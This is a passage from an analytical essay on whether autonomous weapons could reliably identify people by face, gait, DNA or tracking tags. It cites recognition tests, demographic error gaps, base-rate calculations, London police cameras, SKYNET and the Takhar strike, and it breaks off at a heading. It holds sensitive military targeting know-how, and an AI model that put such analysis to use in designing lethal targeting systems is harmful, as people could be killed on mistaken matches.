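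Liu and colleagues tested FarSight, one of the systems BRIAR paid for, on a harder mixture of footage. They used 1,339 videos of 424 people, filmed from long distances or raised positions, including drones. Each watchlist held about 880 people, most of them included only as potential false matches. FarSight can compare gait and body shape as well as faces. The table gives its miss rates at a false alarm rate of 1%.

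| Features compared | Face visible | Face hidden or unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| All of these together | 44.9% | 69.3% |

"Visible" here includes heads only 20 pixels high. The one-to-one comparison, which is more relevant to a weapon sent after one named man, was easier. At a false match rate of 0.1%, FarSight still missed 33.6% of true matches by face and 16.9%, or about one in six, with all features combined.

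A related test gave each system a single frontal photograph of each listed person. At a false alarm rate of 1%, two commercial systems missed 53% and 66% of people, while FarSight missed 32%. Liu and colleagues do not say whether FarSight used only the face in this test. They also do not report results by distance, so FarSight may miss few people at 150 metres and many more at 1,000.

The 1% false alarm rate in these tests is high for a weapon. One in every hundred people not on the list would be wrongly matched to someone on it. The share of matches that are wrong would depend on how many listed people are in view. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but raise the miss rates above those in the table.

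*GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the lens from that of distance. Frontex, the European border agency, helped pay for the study. Seventy volunteers recorded themselves on a phone, as a traveller might before a trip, and the researchers then filmed them from 100 metres away. With a zoom lens, the face was about 210 by 250 pixels. Four recognition models missed 0.7% to 2.1% of true matches, using three reference frames and a threshold meant to give a false match rate of 0.1%.

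Without the zoom, the same faces at the same distance were only 18 by 22 pixels, with about four pixels between the eyes. From a camera on the ground, the best models recognised only about 80% of people, even at a looser setting and after combining 40 frames of video with ten reference frames. From the third floor, they failed almost completely. When Komaty and colleagues set the threshold so that the two error rates were equal, both were between 37% and 44%, compared with 50% for guessing. A camera ten metres up and 100 metres away looks down by only about six degrees, so the low resolution probably caused more of the errors than the angle did.

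This is encouraging for defenders of the proposal, because engineers already know how to build the lenses. However, the volunteers had stopped and turned towards the zoom camera for five to ten seconds. A man crossing a street does not stop and face a drone, and a long lens covers so little of the street at once that something else has to point it at him.

When a face is too small to recognise, a system can't reliably identify the person from their whole body instead. FarSight's gait module put the right person among its top 20 candidates in 93% of searches when faces were visible. But when Komaty and colleagues ran leading gait models on their 70 volunteers, the best average for putting the right person first was 29%. Part of the difference is that it is easier to put the right person in the top 20 than to put them first. FarSight had also trained on BRIAR's own footage, whereas the models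 in the *GaitFace* test had trained on other people's videos and were tested on new viewpoints. An army's models would have the same disadvantage in most places it fights.

Recognising people in drone footage taken from directly overhead is even harder. *VReID-XFD* (2026) reports on a competition to match videos of the same person across drone and ground cameras, using whole-body appearance and no named watchlist. When the footage combined very high altitude, long range and a straight-down view, scores fell to about 10–15%, where 100% means that every correct video is ranked ahead of every wrong one. With many people to choose from, this approaches random guessing.

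### Why distance and height cause errors

With a given lens, doubling the distance halves the width of the face in the picture. The camera that put 18 pixels across a face at 100 metres would put about two across it at a kilometre. SAFR claims to recognise a face 50 pixels wide at that range, which would take about 28 times the magnification. Magnification also enlarges every small shake of the aircraft in the picture.

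Air also distorts the image. Sunlight warms the ground unevenly, and the rising pockets of warm air bend light by slightly different amounts, as in the shimmer above a hot road. Over hundreds of metres, this blurs and warps a face differently from one frame to the next. Software can repair some of the damage, but the gain so far is small. In an earlier version of the BRIAR test, repairing the video lowered FarSight's miss rate from 52.4% to 49.9%. Liu and colleagues warn that repair software can also invent facial features that change who the person appears to be. If the match threshold is the only safeguard against an attack, this is worse than leaving the face blurred, because the altered face could match a target's.

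A steep view hides the features that a passport photograph shows best. If a drone is 300 metres up and 300 metres away along the ground, its camera points down at 45 degrees and captures more of the hair or hat and less of the eyes and mouth. Flying lower makes the view less steep, but people are then more likely to hear or see the drone, and may look up or take cover.

Movement while the shutter is open blurs the image, and in poor light the shutter must stay open longer or the picture becomes grainy. Infrared cameras help at night. The Congressional Research Service notes that American army researchers have developed a way to turn a thermal image into a visible face for comparison, but does not give an error rate for the method. Scarves, goggles, helmets and smoke hide parts of the face, and image processing cannot recover details the camera did not record.

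Injury and age change the face itself. In NIST's 2023 results, a gap of 12 years or more between mugshots raised the best miss rate only to 0.20%, so ageing alone is a minor problem for leading software with good photographs of adults. Neurotechnology's product did worse, missing 2.86%. Grother still lists long-term ageing, injury, very poor images and children among the causes of error. A wanted man may have been a child in the only good photograph of him. Norway's security service, for example, had watched Dhuhulow, the Westgate attacker, since his teens.

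Poor images can cause missed matches, which make the weapon hold its fire, but they can also cause false matches, which could make it fire at the wrong person. Grother shows that comparing faces of 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores for different people, and that false matches become more frequent as the head turns. A network trained on clear faces behaves unpredictably when given images unlike them. A rate of one false match in a million, measured on passport photographs, may therefore not hold at the same threshold on drone video, and an army would have to measure it again in the conditions where it meant to use the weapon.

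### Differences between groups of people

Error rates also depend on who is in the picture. Grother gives false match rates for men aged 20 to 35, using one algorithm from the company Innovatrics and a single worldwide threshold with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000. The actual rate was about one in 24,000 for two different men born in Poland, about one in 2,700 for two born in Kenya, and about one in 1,550 for two born in Ghana. For a Pole and a Ghanaian, it was around one in a million or lower.

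This matters for a weapon because the people on its list and the people in front of it will often come from the same place. Suppose a camera on a Nairobi street checks faces against a watchlist of 300 young Kenyan men. At the nominal rate, an innocent young man would have just under a 1% chance of matching somebody on the list. At the rate for Kenyan men, the chance would be about 10%, treating the comparisons as independent. The worldwide average includes easy comparisons, such as those between Poles and Ghanaians, so it makes the system look safer than it would be in Nairobi.

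Geradts looked at how image quality affects the differences. The main test used 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups and eight recognition systems. The groups hardly differed on passport-style pictures. On simulated security-camera pictures and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average among people of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry, and very rare among Europeans. The passport-style result offers little reassurance, because Grother's figures come from real application photographs. Geradts also used a threshold of one false match in a thousand, and a test of that size could easily miss differences in much rarer errors.

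Another difficulty with artificial faces is that an image generator may make members of some groups look too much alike. Geradts found that one generator did this, and one measure of the bias was roughly half as large with a second generator. Tests with real photographs still found bias in the same direction. With the commercial system, the false match rate for Indian faces, the worst-affected group, was 8.7 times the rate for white faces. The rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men. The gaps were smaller in seven open-source systems, where the highest group rate was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest.

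Systems also fail to match some people more often than others. A 2023 study for the Department of Homeland Security, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, tested how well 158 systems matched volunteers to earlier pictures of themselves. In 99% of the systems, lighter-skinned people received higher similarity scores. A 2025 study for the same department found that, in certain realistic trials, some current systems with older detection methods detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people. A system can therefore be worse at recognising a dark-skinned man on its list and, when it does detect a face, more likely to confuse two men from the same country.

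Greater accuracy alone has not closed these gaps. The newest system in Geradts's test, which uses the same technique for faces as FarSight, was the most accurate on still pictures but had the largest group differences on video. Image quality explained little of the difference in scores between groups. The most effective remedy measured how strongly each new face resembled a fixed set of 600 unrelated faces and adjusted that face's scores accordingly. This cut the ratio between the highest and lowest group rates from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3 on real photographs degraded to security-camera quality. An army could also set a stricter threshold for a particular population, but it would then miss more matches in that population.

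### What nobody has measured in public

Almost everyone in the long-range tests was a volunteer who walked a set route, and many stopped or faced the camera when asked. NIST excluded the detection of evasion from its video test. No published result gives error rates for people hiding their faces from a drone, running under fire or wearing helmets in smoke. The nearest available figure is the 82.5% miss rate of FarSight's face recognition on BRIAR clips with hidden faces.

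The reference photographs were also better than an army should expect to have. The researchers had high-quality pictures of each volunteer, often from several angles, and knew who was in them. An intelligence service may have only one old picture from a phone or social media page, possibly with the wrong name attached.

Most of the published systems used more powerful computers than a small weapon could easily carry. FarSight processed about seven frames of high-definition video a second on workstation graphics cards that can each draw 300 watts. A drone could send its video to a larger computer, but it would then need a radio link, which storing the watchlist on board is meant to avoid.

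No armed force has published the threshold it would use for an attack, and the existing drone tests could not validate a strict one. Suppose an army wanted 95% confidence that its system raised false alarms for fewer than one unlisted person in 100,000. It would have to test the system on about 300,000 different unlisted people in realistic conditions, even if none of them set off a false alarm. The main test of FarSight had 424 people in its videos.

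## How likely it is that a match is the right person

A face recognition system can falsely match very few of the people it scans and still be wrong nearly every time it declares a match. In 2026 the British Transport Police tried out live face recognition at some of London's busiest stations. By June they had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a post by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. That is a false alert rate of about 0.0003%. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, reports the same rate for its street cameras in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025), but almost all of its alerts are correct.

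The 0.0003% figure is the share of scanned faces that set off a false alert. The argument's second premise is about the share of matches that identify the right person, which also depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera.

### Bayes' rule

The *base rate* is how common the wanted person is among those scanned, before any match is considered. Bayes' rule combines it with the system's error rates. In words, the chance that a match is right equals the number of correct matches to expect, divided by the number of all matches to expect, correct and false together. In symbols, let W mean that the person in view is the wanted one, and M that the system declares a match:

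P(W | M) = P(M | W) × P(W) / [P(M | W) × P(W) + P(M | not W) × P(not W)]

The upright bar means "given that". P(M | W) is the chance of a match given that this is the wanted person, or 100% minus the miss rate. P(M | not W) is the chance of a match given that it is somebody else. Laboratories measure both. P(W) is the base rate, which cannot be found by testing the software. Anyone deciding whether to fire needs P(W | M), the chance that this is the wanted person given a match.

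Lawyers use the term "prosecutor's fallacy" for confusing the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. For example, a prosecutor tells the jury that only one innocent person in 1,000 would match the sample from the crime scene, and the jury wrongly concludes that the defendant has only a one in 1,000 chance of being innocent. In a city of a million people, about 1,000 innocent residents would match.

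### A crowd and a house

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone scans 10,000 people in a city, one of whom is a wanted man. The system recognises him 90% of the time and falsely matches one in 1,000 of the others. On average, it would produce 0.9 correct matches and about 10 false ones (9,999 × 0.001), so about 8% of matches would be correct (0.9 out of 10.9). A weapon that fired at every match would attack about eleven people on average, about ten of whom would not be the wanted man.

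Now suppose intelligence officers know the man is one of ten people in a house, each equally likely to be him. The same drone, with the same software, sees one of the ten. The chance that this person is the man and the software declares a match is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The chance that this person is someone else and the software still declares a match is 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009. A match is therefore right about 99% of the time.

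The camera is the same in the crowd and the house, so in both places a match multiplies the odds that the person is the wanted man by 900, which is the recognition rate divided by the false match rate. The odds before a match are 1 to 9,999 in the crowd and 1 to 9 in the house.

With a recognition rate of 60% and a false match rate of 2%, a match multiplies the odds that the person is the right one by only 30. Such a match is right about 0.3% of the time in the crowd and 77% in the house. These poorer rates are not unreasonably pessimistic, since the FarSight system recognised 55% of listed people with visible faces in long-range and drone footage, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The table also includes two cases in which the officers are less sure that the man is in the house.

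| Situation | Chance before the match | After a match (90% and 0.1%) | After a match (60% and 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wanted man among 10,000 people | 0.01% | 8% | 0.3% |
| One of ten in a house, certainly there | 10% | 99% | 77% |
| One of ten in a house, 50% likely to be there | 5% | 98% | 61% |
| One of ten in a house, 10% likely to be there | 1% | 90% | 23% |

An army could set a stricter threshold for a match, which would work if the software were good enough. For a match in the crowd to be right 99% of the time, the software could falsely match no more than about one person in 1.1 million, while still recognizing the wanted man 90% of the time. The published drone tests are much too small to establish a rate like that. The weapon could instead scan everybody first and consider only the highest score. This helps if the wanted man is in the crowd, but if he isn't, the highest score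 belongs to somebody else.

### When the intelligence is wrong

The 99% for the house depends mostly on somebody having narrowed the search from a city to ten people before the drone arrived, perhaps by tracking a phone or asking an informant. If the man lent his phone to a cousin, the ten people in the house may not include him.

An accurate camera gives some protection against bad intelligence, because the absence of a match can expose it. Suppose the officers think it 50% likely that the man is in the house, the drone gets a usable view of all ten people, and the better system matches none of them. The chance that he is there drops to about 9%.

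A face match, however high its similarity score, cannot show whether the man was in the house at all. If he was never there, the better system still has about a 1% chance of matching at least one of the ten people to him, and the poorer system has about an 18% chance. The operators would then have an informant's report and a face match that agree. Assuming that the man was there, they would calculate a 99% chance of having found him with the better system, or 77% with the poorer one, when the true chance is zero.

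The calculation for the house also treats the other nine people as strangers to the wanted man. In a family home some of them may be his brothers or sons, who are likelier than strangers to resemble him. Suppose he is there with one brother, whom the better system would mistake for him one time in five. The expected number of correct matches from scanning all ten people is still 0.9, but the expected number of false ones rises from 0.009 to about 0.21. A match is then right about 81% of the time instead of 99%. (One in five is a guess. The right figure would depend on the software, the family and the quality of the picture.)

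### Longer watchlists

A longer list of wanted people brings more false matches, as the ACLU's test on members of Congress showed. Suppose the drone over the crowd is searching for ten men instead of one, and nine of them are in another city. Each has the same one-in-1,000 chance of being falsely matched to a passer-by. The expected number of false matches rises from 10 to about 100, while the expected number of correct ones stays at 0.9, so a match is now right less than 1% of the time.

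The National Physical Laboratory, the United Kingdom's measurement institute, has tested how watchlist size affects false matches in software from Corsight, the company whose product the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras on busy London streets in 2022. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. It falsely matched one in 57,000 unlisted people when the watchlist held 1,800 pictures, and one in 5,700 when it held 18,000.

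At those rates, if exactly one person in the crowd of 10,000 is on the watchlist, a match is right about 84% of the time with the shorter list and 34% with the longer one.

Both rates are rough estimates. The National Physical Laboratory ran the search against about 180,000 pictures and scaled the results down, assuming that false matches grow in proportion to the length of the list. That assumption is reasonable when false matches are rare, but the rates are based on few cases, because only three of the volunteers set off a false alert even against the full list.

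A longer watchlist makes a match less reliable only when the added people are unlikely to be there. If all ten men on the drone's list were in the crowd, the system would make about 9 correct matches and 100 false ones, and a match would again be right about 8% of the time. An army that loaded a nationwide list onto a drone flying over one village would add thousands of chances of a false match and hardly any of a correct one. It could cut the list to people it expected to find in that village, but it would then be relying on its intelligence again.

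### Live face recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police parks vans with cameras on busy streets and compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Its latest annual report shows that from September 2024 to September 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces and set off 10 false alerts, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. The force's public log of deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), counts every alert. Its entries for January to August 2026 add up to about 4.0 million faces and 2,372 alerts, of which the police recorded 13 as false.

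If the log is accurate, more than 99% of the alerts were right. Officers marked a few dozen alerts as true but unconfirmed, and a handful of entries are inconsistent. Even if all of those alerts were false, about 98% would still have been right.

The result was this good because the system gave a false alert for only about one in 300,000 faces, and because the base rate was fairly high. About one face in 1,700 belonged to somebody on the watchlist whom the system recognised. For most deployments the watchlist has 17,000 to 18,000 entries, and the police mainly take the cameras to places with a lot of crime.

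Two trials with fixed cameras show how much location can matter. In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned 470,000 faces and recorded one false alert and 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. More than 60% of those arrested had committed their offences in Croydon. The railway trial scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly resulting from it, as Liang reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). Location may not explain the whole difference, because the two forces may have used different watchlists and settings, and the railway cameras may have missed wanted people who did walk past.

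The share of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, SE Londoner reports. The 2020 figure is a poor measure of the old software because it comes from only eight alerts, seven of which were false.

The results from London's cameras are the best available evidence for the second premise. The 13 false alerts came from a list of more than 17,000 entries, so a search for one average person on it would have had well under a 1% chance of producing a false alert in those eight months. If a drone could recognise faces as reliably as these cameras do, the base rate would be a much smaller obstacle to the proposal. But the cameras stand close to a pavement, and people walk towards them in the open. Nobody has shown that a drone can do as well. The log also doesn't record missed matches, because the police don't know which wanted people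 walked past unrecognised.

A correct match doesn't determine what to do with the person. On one road during the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, the system raised 40 alerts in a day, all correct. The police made 21 arrests, recorded another outcome for five people and took no action on the other 14.

Trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, a statement on a court ruling that upheld the force's policy. The system falsely flagged 10 people, according to the force's annual report. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. Eight of the 10 were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically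 significant.

Cameras near London Bridge wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson in February 2024, and officers held him for about 30 minutes even though he showed them identity documents, SE Londoner reports. He told the BBC that the stop had been "intimidating" and "aggressive", but he went home afterwards and later helped bring a legal challenge. If a drone had fired when the alert came, he would have had no chance to show his documents.

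The Metropolitan Police can count false alerts because officers stop the person, look at them and can ask who they are. An army that kills on a match can't question the person afterwards. Unless somebody recovers and identifies the body, the army may record a stranger's death as a success and so overestimate the weapon's accuracy.

Police can accept more false alerts than users of autonomous weapons can, because police mistakes are easier to correct. The National Physical Laboratory cites official guidance that a system should falsely flag fewer than one person in 1,000 in most police operations. At a rate of one in 1,000, most of the matches in the crowd of 10,000 were wrong.

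### SKYNET and phone users in Pakistan

The best-known argument about base rates and American targeting concerns phone records rather than faces. In May 2015 The Intercept published slides leaked by Edward Snowden from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described SKYNET, a program that scored mobile phone users in Pakistan by how closely their travel and calling habits resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and travelled to meet militants for his work. Zaidan denied belonging to al-Qaeda.

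Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup analyzed the numbers in Ars Technica in February 2016. According to the slides, the NSA had records for about 55 million phone users. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, one version of the program falsely flagged 0.18% of other people, and an improved version falsely flagged 0.008%. Applied to 55 million people, those rates give about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. For half of the people flagged by the improved version to be couriers, Pakistan would have needed about 8,800 couriers, since the program would miss half of them.

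The rates themselves were unreliable. The developers knew of only seven couriers, and trained the program on six to see whether it could find the seventh. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that seven couriers were far too few to train and test such a model. The false alarm rate of 0.008% came from a sample of 100,000 people, which means eight people wrongly flagged.

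Grothoff and Porup suggested that the program might have contributed to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that month that the slides did not support this. The slides showed a program under development, and its output could have been leads for analysts to investigate rather than a list of people to kill.

The reply is good as far as the slides go. Suppose Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, which is another guess. The better version would flag 500 of them along with 4,400 other people, so about 10% of the names would be right. An analyst choosing phone users at random would find, on average, one courier in 55,000 attempts. The list would therefore be very useful for deciding whom to investigate, but terrible for deciding whom to attack without further checks.

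Zaidan sued the American government in 2017, saying that he was on its kill list. A federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because a high score from SKYNET did not show that he was on that list. The ruling did not settle how analysts used the scores. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records such as who called whom and from where. His statement is evidence that phone records contributed to killings, but not that SKYNET's scores did.

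Human checks may not have corrected the error in Zaidan's case. The slides gave his watchlist number and described him as a member of al-Qaeda, so someone had apparently already put him on a watchlist. An analyst who looked him up to test SKYNET's result would have found an official record that supported it.

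## Identifying and tracking a person with an embedded device

The argument's third premise is that a device lodged in the body can confirm a person's identity or keep track of someone already identified. DNA can confirm identity with great certainty, but this requires a clean sample, time for analysis, and a DNA profile on file for comparison. Tracking is easier, and police and armed forces already do it by following cars and phones. However, if the original identification was wrong, they will track the wrong person. In September 2010, American forces in Afghanistan followed a phone and, on the best available evidence, killed the wrong man and nine other people.

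### Who a person is, where he is, and whether he is the same man

The premise combines three tasks that a wildlife biologist would keep separate. Nyagudi's projectile would report a DNA profile, much as a blood test can show which litter a wolf came from. A transmitter fired into a man would show where he is, as a satellite collar does for a wolf. A dye on his skin would show that he is the same man who was marked earlier, as a notch in the ear identifies a wolf that was caught before.

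Of face, DNA and tracking tag, only the DNA reading could expose a false face match. A transmitter in the body does have one advantage over a phone, because the person carrying it can't lend it to someone else.

### What a DNA profile contains

A forensic DNA profile covers only a tiny part of a person's DNA. Laboratories count how many times a short stretch of DNA repeats at each of a set of places called markers. Everyone inherits one count from each parent, so each marker gives a pair of numbers, such as 12 and 15. The profile is the list of these pairs.

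Suppose 20% of the copies of a marker in a population have 12 repeats and 25% have 15. A person can inherit the 12 from the mother and the 15 from the father, or the other way round, so 2 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 10%, of people have that pair. One such marker therefore does little to identify anyone. But if people inherit the markers independently, the shares multiply. Two markers like this one would match one unrelated person in 100, and sixteen would match one in 10 quadrillion, which is over a million times the number of people alive.

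Relatives match more often. With the same made-up frequencies, two full brothers would share the same pair at any one marker about 39% of the time and at all sixteen about once in four million. Identical twins would match at every marker. For other brothers, the DNA test is still far better than a face camera, which might easily confuse two brothers in the same house.

Identifying someone from a DNA profile, however, requires comparing it with a stored sample from the same person or with samples from his relatives. A DNA reading from a gunman during the Westgate siege would have given the Kenyan forces a list of numbers, but not his identity unless they had a matching record.

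John Butler, a forensic DNA expert at NIST, said in Live Science's *Rapid ID of bin Laden Uses Relatives' DNA Matches* that DNA from one relative might be enough to identify someone with very rare gene variants, while someone with a more common profile might require DNA from more relatives.

A DNA profile with no name attached can still be used to recognize a person. If the DNA on a bomb matches that of a man at a checkpoint, he has probably handled the bomb or something that touched it. That may be more useful than his name in deciding whether to arrest him.

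### Mixed samples, contamination and waiting

The odds above apply to a sample from one person. A sample from two people can have four counts at a marker, say 12, 13, 15 and 17, and it may be unclear which belong together. The simplest method is to check only whether both of a person's counts appear in the mixture. If those four counts make up 75% of all copies in the population, about 56% of people pass at that marker (0.75 × 0.75). Over sixteen such markers, roughly one unrelated person in 10,000 would pass, compared with one in 10 quadrillion for a single-person sample. Analysts can recover some of the lost certainty by measuring how much DNA has each count.

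Mixtures of DNA would be common where such a weapon might operate. In a mall full of wounded people, an attacker may have several victims' blood on his clothes. The fly-shaped robot that Israel Defense imagined could take a hair from a coat that somebody else wore the day before. A projectile that drew blood from inside the body, as in Nyagudi's version, would probably get a cleaner sample, though it would have to pass through the same clothes.

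Contamination can also cause false matches, however unlikely a coincidental match is. If stray DNA caused the device to report the wanted man's profile by mistake once in 10,000 readings, the chance of a false match would be about one in 10,000, even though a coincidental match would be a trillion times less likely.

DNA identification also takes time, even with the "rapid DNA" machines police use to speed it up. These carry out the laboratory steps automatically in one box, usually on a fresh cheek swab. A sample contains too little DNA to read directly, so the machine copies it through repeated cycles of heating and cooling, then sorts the copies by length. Israel Defense allows "just a few seconds" for the whole decision about a human target, but the copying alone takes long enough for a gunman to walk through much of a shopping mall.

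### The identification of Osama bin Laden

American commandos killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Abbottabad, Pakistan, on 2 May 2011. The United States had strong reason to be sure whom it had killed, and officials explained in unusual detail how they checked his identity.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Background Briefing with Senior Defense Officials from the Pentagon* (2011), the commandos recognised Osama bin Laden by sight, and a woman whom officials took to be one of his wives identified him by name. CIA specialists then compared photographs of the body with known pictures and put their certainty at 95%, and DNA testing followed. ABC7's *Bin Laden's DNA match made within hours* reports that the match took only hours, when such tests sometimes took days or weeks, and that the team also measured the body at over six feet four inches.

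The Hindu reports that laboratories analysed Osama bin Laden's DNA after he had been killed in a raid and buried at sea, but on the same day. The case for the raid had been circumstantial. The compound had walls up to 18 feet high, and its residents burned their own rubbish. Analysts reasoned that al-Qaeda, which was short of money, would have paid for such a place only for bin Laden or his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri.

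The quick result also depended on samples that American officials had collected from several of bin Laden's relatives in the years since the attacks of 11 September 2001. His family was large and well known, and few governments would spend years collecting samples to identify a mid-level commander whose name they were unsure of.

At a second briefing on 7 May, an intelligence official put the chance of mistaken identity at about one in 11.8 quadrillion, according to the transcript of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Background Briefing with Senior Intelligence Official at the Pentagon* (2011).

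That number almost certainly covers only coincidental matches between strangers. It can't include the chance that somebody swapped two sample tubes, and it may not rule out a brother. Moisse (2011), in *Osama Bin Laden*, compares the method to a paternity test. A comparison with bin Laden's mother would fit any of her sons equally well, but a comparison with one of his children would distinguish him from his brothers. When The Hindu reported on the match, officials had not disclosed which relatives' DNA they used, though experts told the newspaper that at least one was probably a parent or child.

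None of this is a good reason to doubt the identification. The Americans had the body, and several checks agreed: two laboratories tested the DNA separately, a member of the household named him, and al-Qaeda itself announced his death.

### Wounding someone to find out who he is

Nyagudi wants the weapon to identify adversaries "before they are killed or captured". But a projectile that embeds itself in a person's body wounds them, and the weapon would fire it before identifying them. The proposal is circular because the DNA result can't justify the shot that obtains it. The attacker needs some other reason to use force, and that reason may make the DNA result unnecessary.

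If the person is already shooting at people, that would justify the projectile, but it would ordinarily also justify stopping him by other means. He would be just as dangerous if his profile matched nobody on file, and waiting for the result would give him time to shoot more people. His identity would matter afterwards to investigators looking for whoever sent him, and they could take a sample once he was captured or dead.

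Sometimes, though, it isn't obvious what a person with a gun is doing. The Kenyan soldiers who fired on an unmarked police team at Westgate badly needed to know who the men were. A DNA reading would have helped only if the police had their officers' profiles on file, and only after each officer had been shot with a projectile. A signalling device that the police chose to wear would have done the job without hurting anyone. Nyagudi in fact describes a whole group of autonomous weapons that depend on such friend-or-foe devices. (Shoppers don't wear them, so a weapon could not treat everyone without a signal as an enemy.)

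The more promising defence is that firing a small projectile is a lesser use of force and so needs less evidence. Police may stop a man on suspicion too weak to convict him. Likewise, a weapon might fire a DNA device after a doubtful face match, and fire to kill only if the DNA also matched. In the earlier example of one wanted man in a crowd of 10,000, the better face system produced about eleven matches, ten of them false. With the DNA check, the weapon would wound those ten strangers instead of killing them.

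That would be much better than killing them, but it would still mean shooting ten people only because they resembled someone. A projectile that can get through clothing and skin can also blind a person or cut an artery. People who have just been shot may run or reach for a weapon, which the machine might classify as hostile behaviour. The law restricts any force against people it protects from attack, including a projectile fired as a test.

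The circularity would mostly disappear if a robot could take a sample without injuring the person, as the imagined fly would by collecting a hair. The robot would still have to land on the right person and avoid picking up somebody else's hair, and the person would have to stay where he was until the result came back.

### The Army's "tagging" contracts

The best-known research project on tagging people funded by the United States Army involved no device in the body. In the autumn of 2011, the Army awarded about half a dozen contracts for finding faces from above, following targets and detecting "adversarial intent", according to Earth Imaging Journal's *Not Just Another Pretty Face* (2011).

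Progeny Systems received funding for drone-mounted software called "Long Range, Non-cooperative, Biometric Tagging, Tracking and Location". "Non-cooperative" means that the person isn't posing for the camera and may not know about it. The tag was a stored description of the person's face. UAS Vision reports that Progeny had developed software for the difficult task of building a three-dimensional model of a face from ordinary flat pictures.

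The purpose was to keep track of a person who went out of sight. Tim Faltemier, the company's lead biometrics researcher, gave the example of a man who walks into a house and comes out again: "we'll know it was the same guy who went in". Like a notch in a wolf's ear, this identifies the same individual again without establishing who he is. It could work for a man nobody had named, and if someone had named him wrongly, the error would not lower the confidence of the match.

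Faltemier was describing an aim, because Progeny had only just started. Later results suggest it was ambitious. In the VReID-XFD competition, which set a similar task based on whole-body appearance, scores were close to random guessing on the hardest overhead footage. A face model could do better when the face is visible, but a man leaving a house may have put on a hat that hides it.

Another of the contracts was for recognising people's intentions. Popular Science's *Army Developing Drones That Can Recognize Your Face From a Distance* describes a "human behavior engine" that would combine informants' reports with other information. A person's intentions are closer to what an attacker needs to know than a name is, but recognising them is much harder to test, because a wrong guess may never come to light.

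By 2011 the Pentagon had tried tiny transmitters, lingering scents and "human thermal fingerprints" (heat signatures) to follow its enemies, according to Wired's *U.S. Army Developing Drones to Tag, Track, Locate and Identify 'Adversarial Intent'* (2011). Any of these could help a drone find a person again, but someone would first have to tag the right person.

### Tracking chips in Pakistan and police GPS darts

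Reports from Pakistan's tribal areas in 2009 show that targeting by tag depends heavily on the person who places it. The Guardian reported that, according to local people, the CIA was paying informants to plant small electronic chips near militants' houses to guide drone strikes. The Taliban circulated a video in which a young man confessed to planting chips and to scattering them carelessly for the money, and they reportedly killed him.

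A confession to captors like these is poor evidence, and the CIA did not publicly confirm that the chips existed. If they did exist, they marked houses, so a strike would have depended on the informant's word about who lived there. An informant paid per chip had a reason to overstate the number of militants.

Police GPS darts are much better documented. A launcher on a patrol car fires a tag that sticks to a fleeing car, and officers can then drop back and follow it on a map. The dart can miss or fall off, and the driver can abandon the car. These failures need not hurt anybody, because the tag lets the police postpone using force and identify the driver when they catch up with him. Using the tag to aim a missile would remove that advantage.

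### The Takhar strike

Armed forces have relied on phones more than any other tracking tag. People carry and charge their phones voluntarily, so nobody has to fire a tag into them. Nyagudi also proposes that robots hunt attackers through their phone and radio signals. An American strike in Takhar, a province in northern Afghanistan, is the best-documented case of phone tracking going wrong.

On the morning of 2 September 2010, aircraft attacked one car in a six-car convoy on a remote road. ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, announced that day that the target was the Taliban's deputy "shadow governor" for Takhar, a post in the Taliban's rival administration. It said he was also a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, another armed group.

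According to ISAF Joint Command's *Coalition forces conduct precision strike against senior IMU member in Takhar province* (2010), the strike followed days of tracking and careful planning to ensure that no civilians were present, and killed or injured eight to 12 insurgents. Observers had "positively identified" several passengers carrying weapons, but the term, used in its ordinary military sense, did not establish why the men had them. Two days later, ISAF Joint Command's *Senior Taliban military commissioner captured in Takhar* (2010) named the dead man as Muhammad Amin.

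Clark (2011) reports in *The Takhar attack* that the provincial governor, the police chief and President Hamid Karzai objected at once, saying that the aircraft had hit people campaigning in the parliamentary election. The strike killed ten people and injured seven.

The most prominent of the dead was Zabet Amanullah, who was campaigning for a nephew. In *Kill/Capture* (Grey and Edge, 2011), survivors said that two explosions destroyed the car and that helicopters then fired at those still alive. Police had escorted the convoy for part of its route because the campaigners feared a Taliban attack.

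#### The American account

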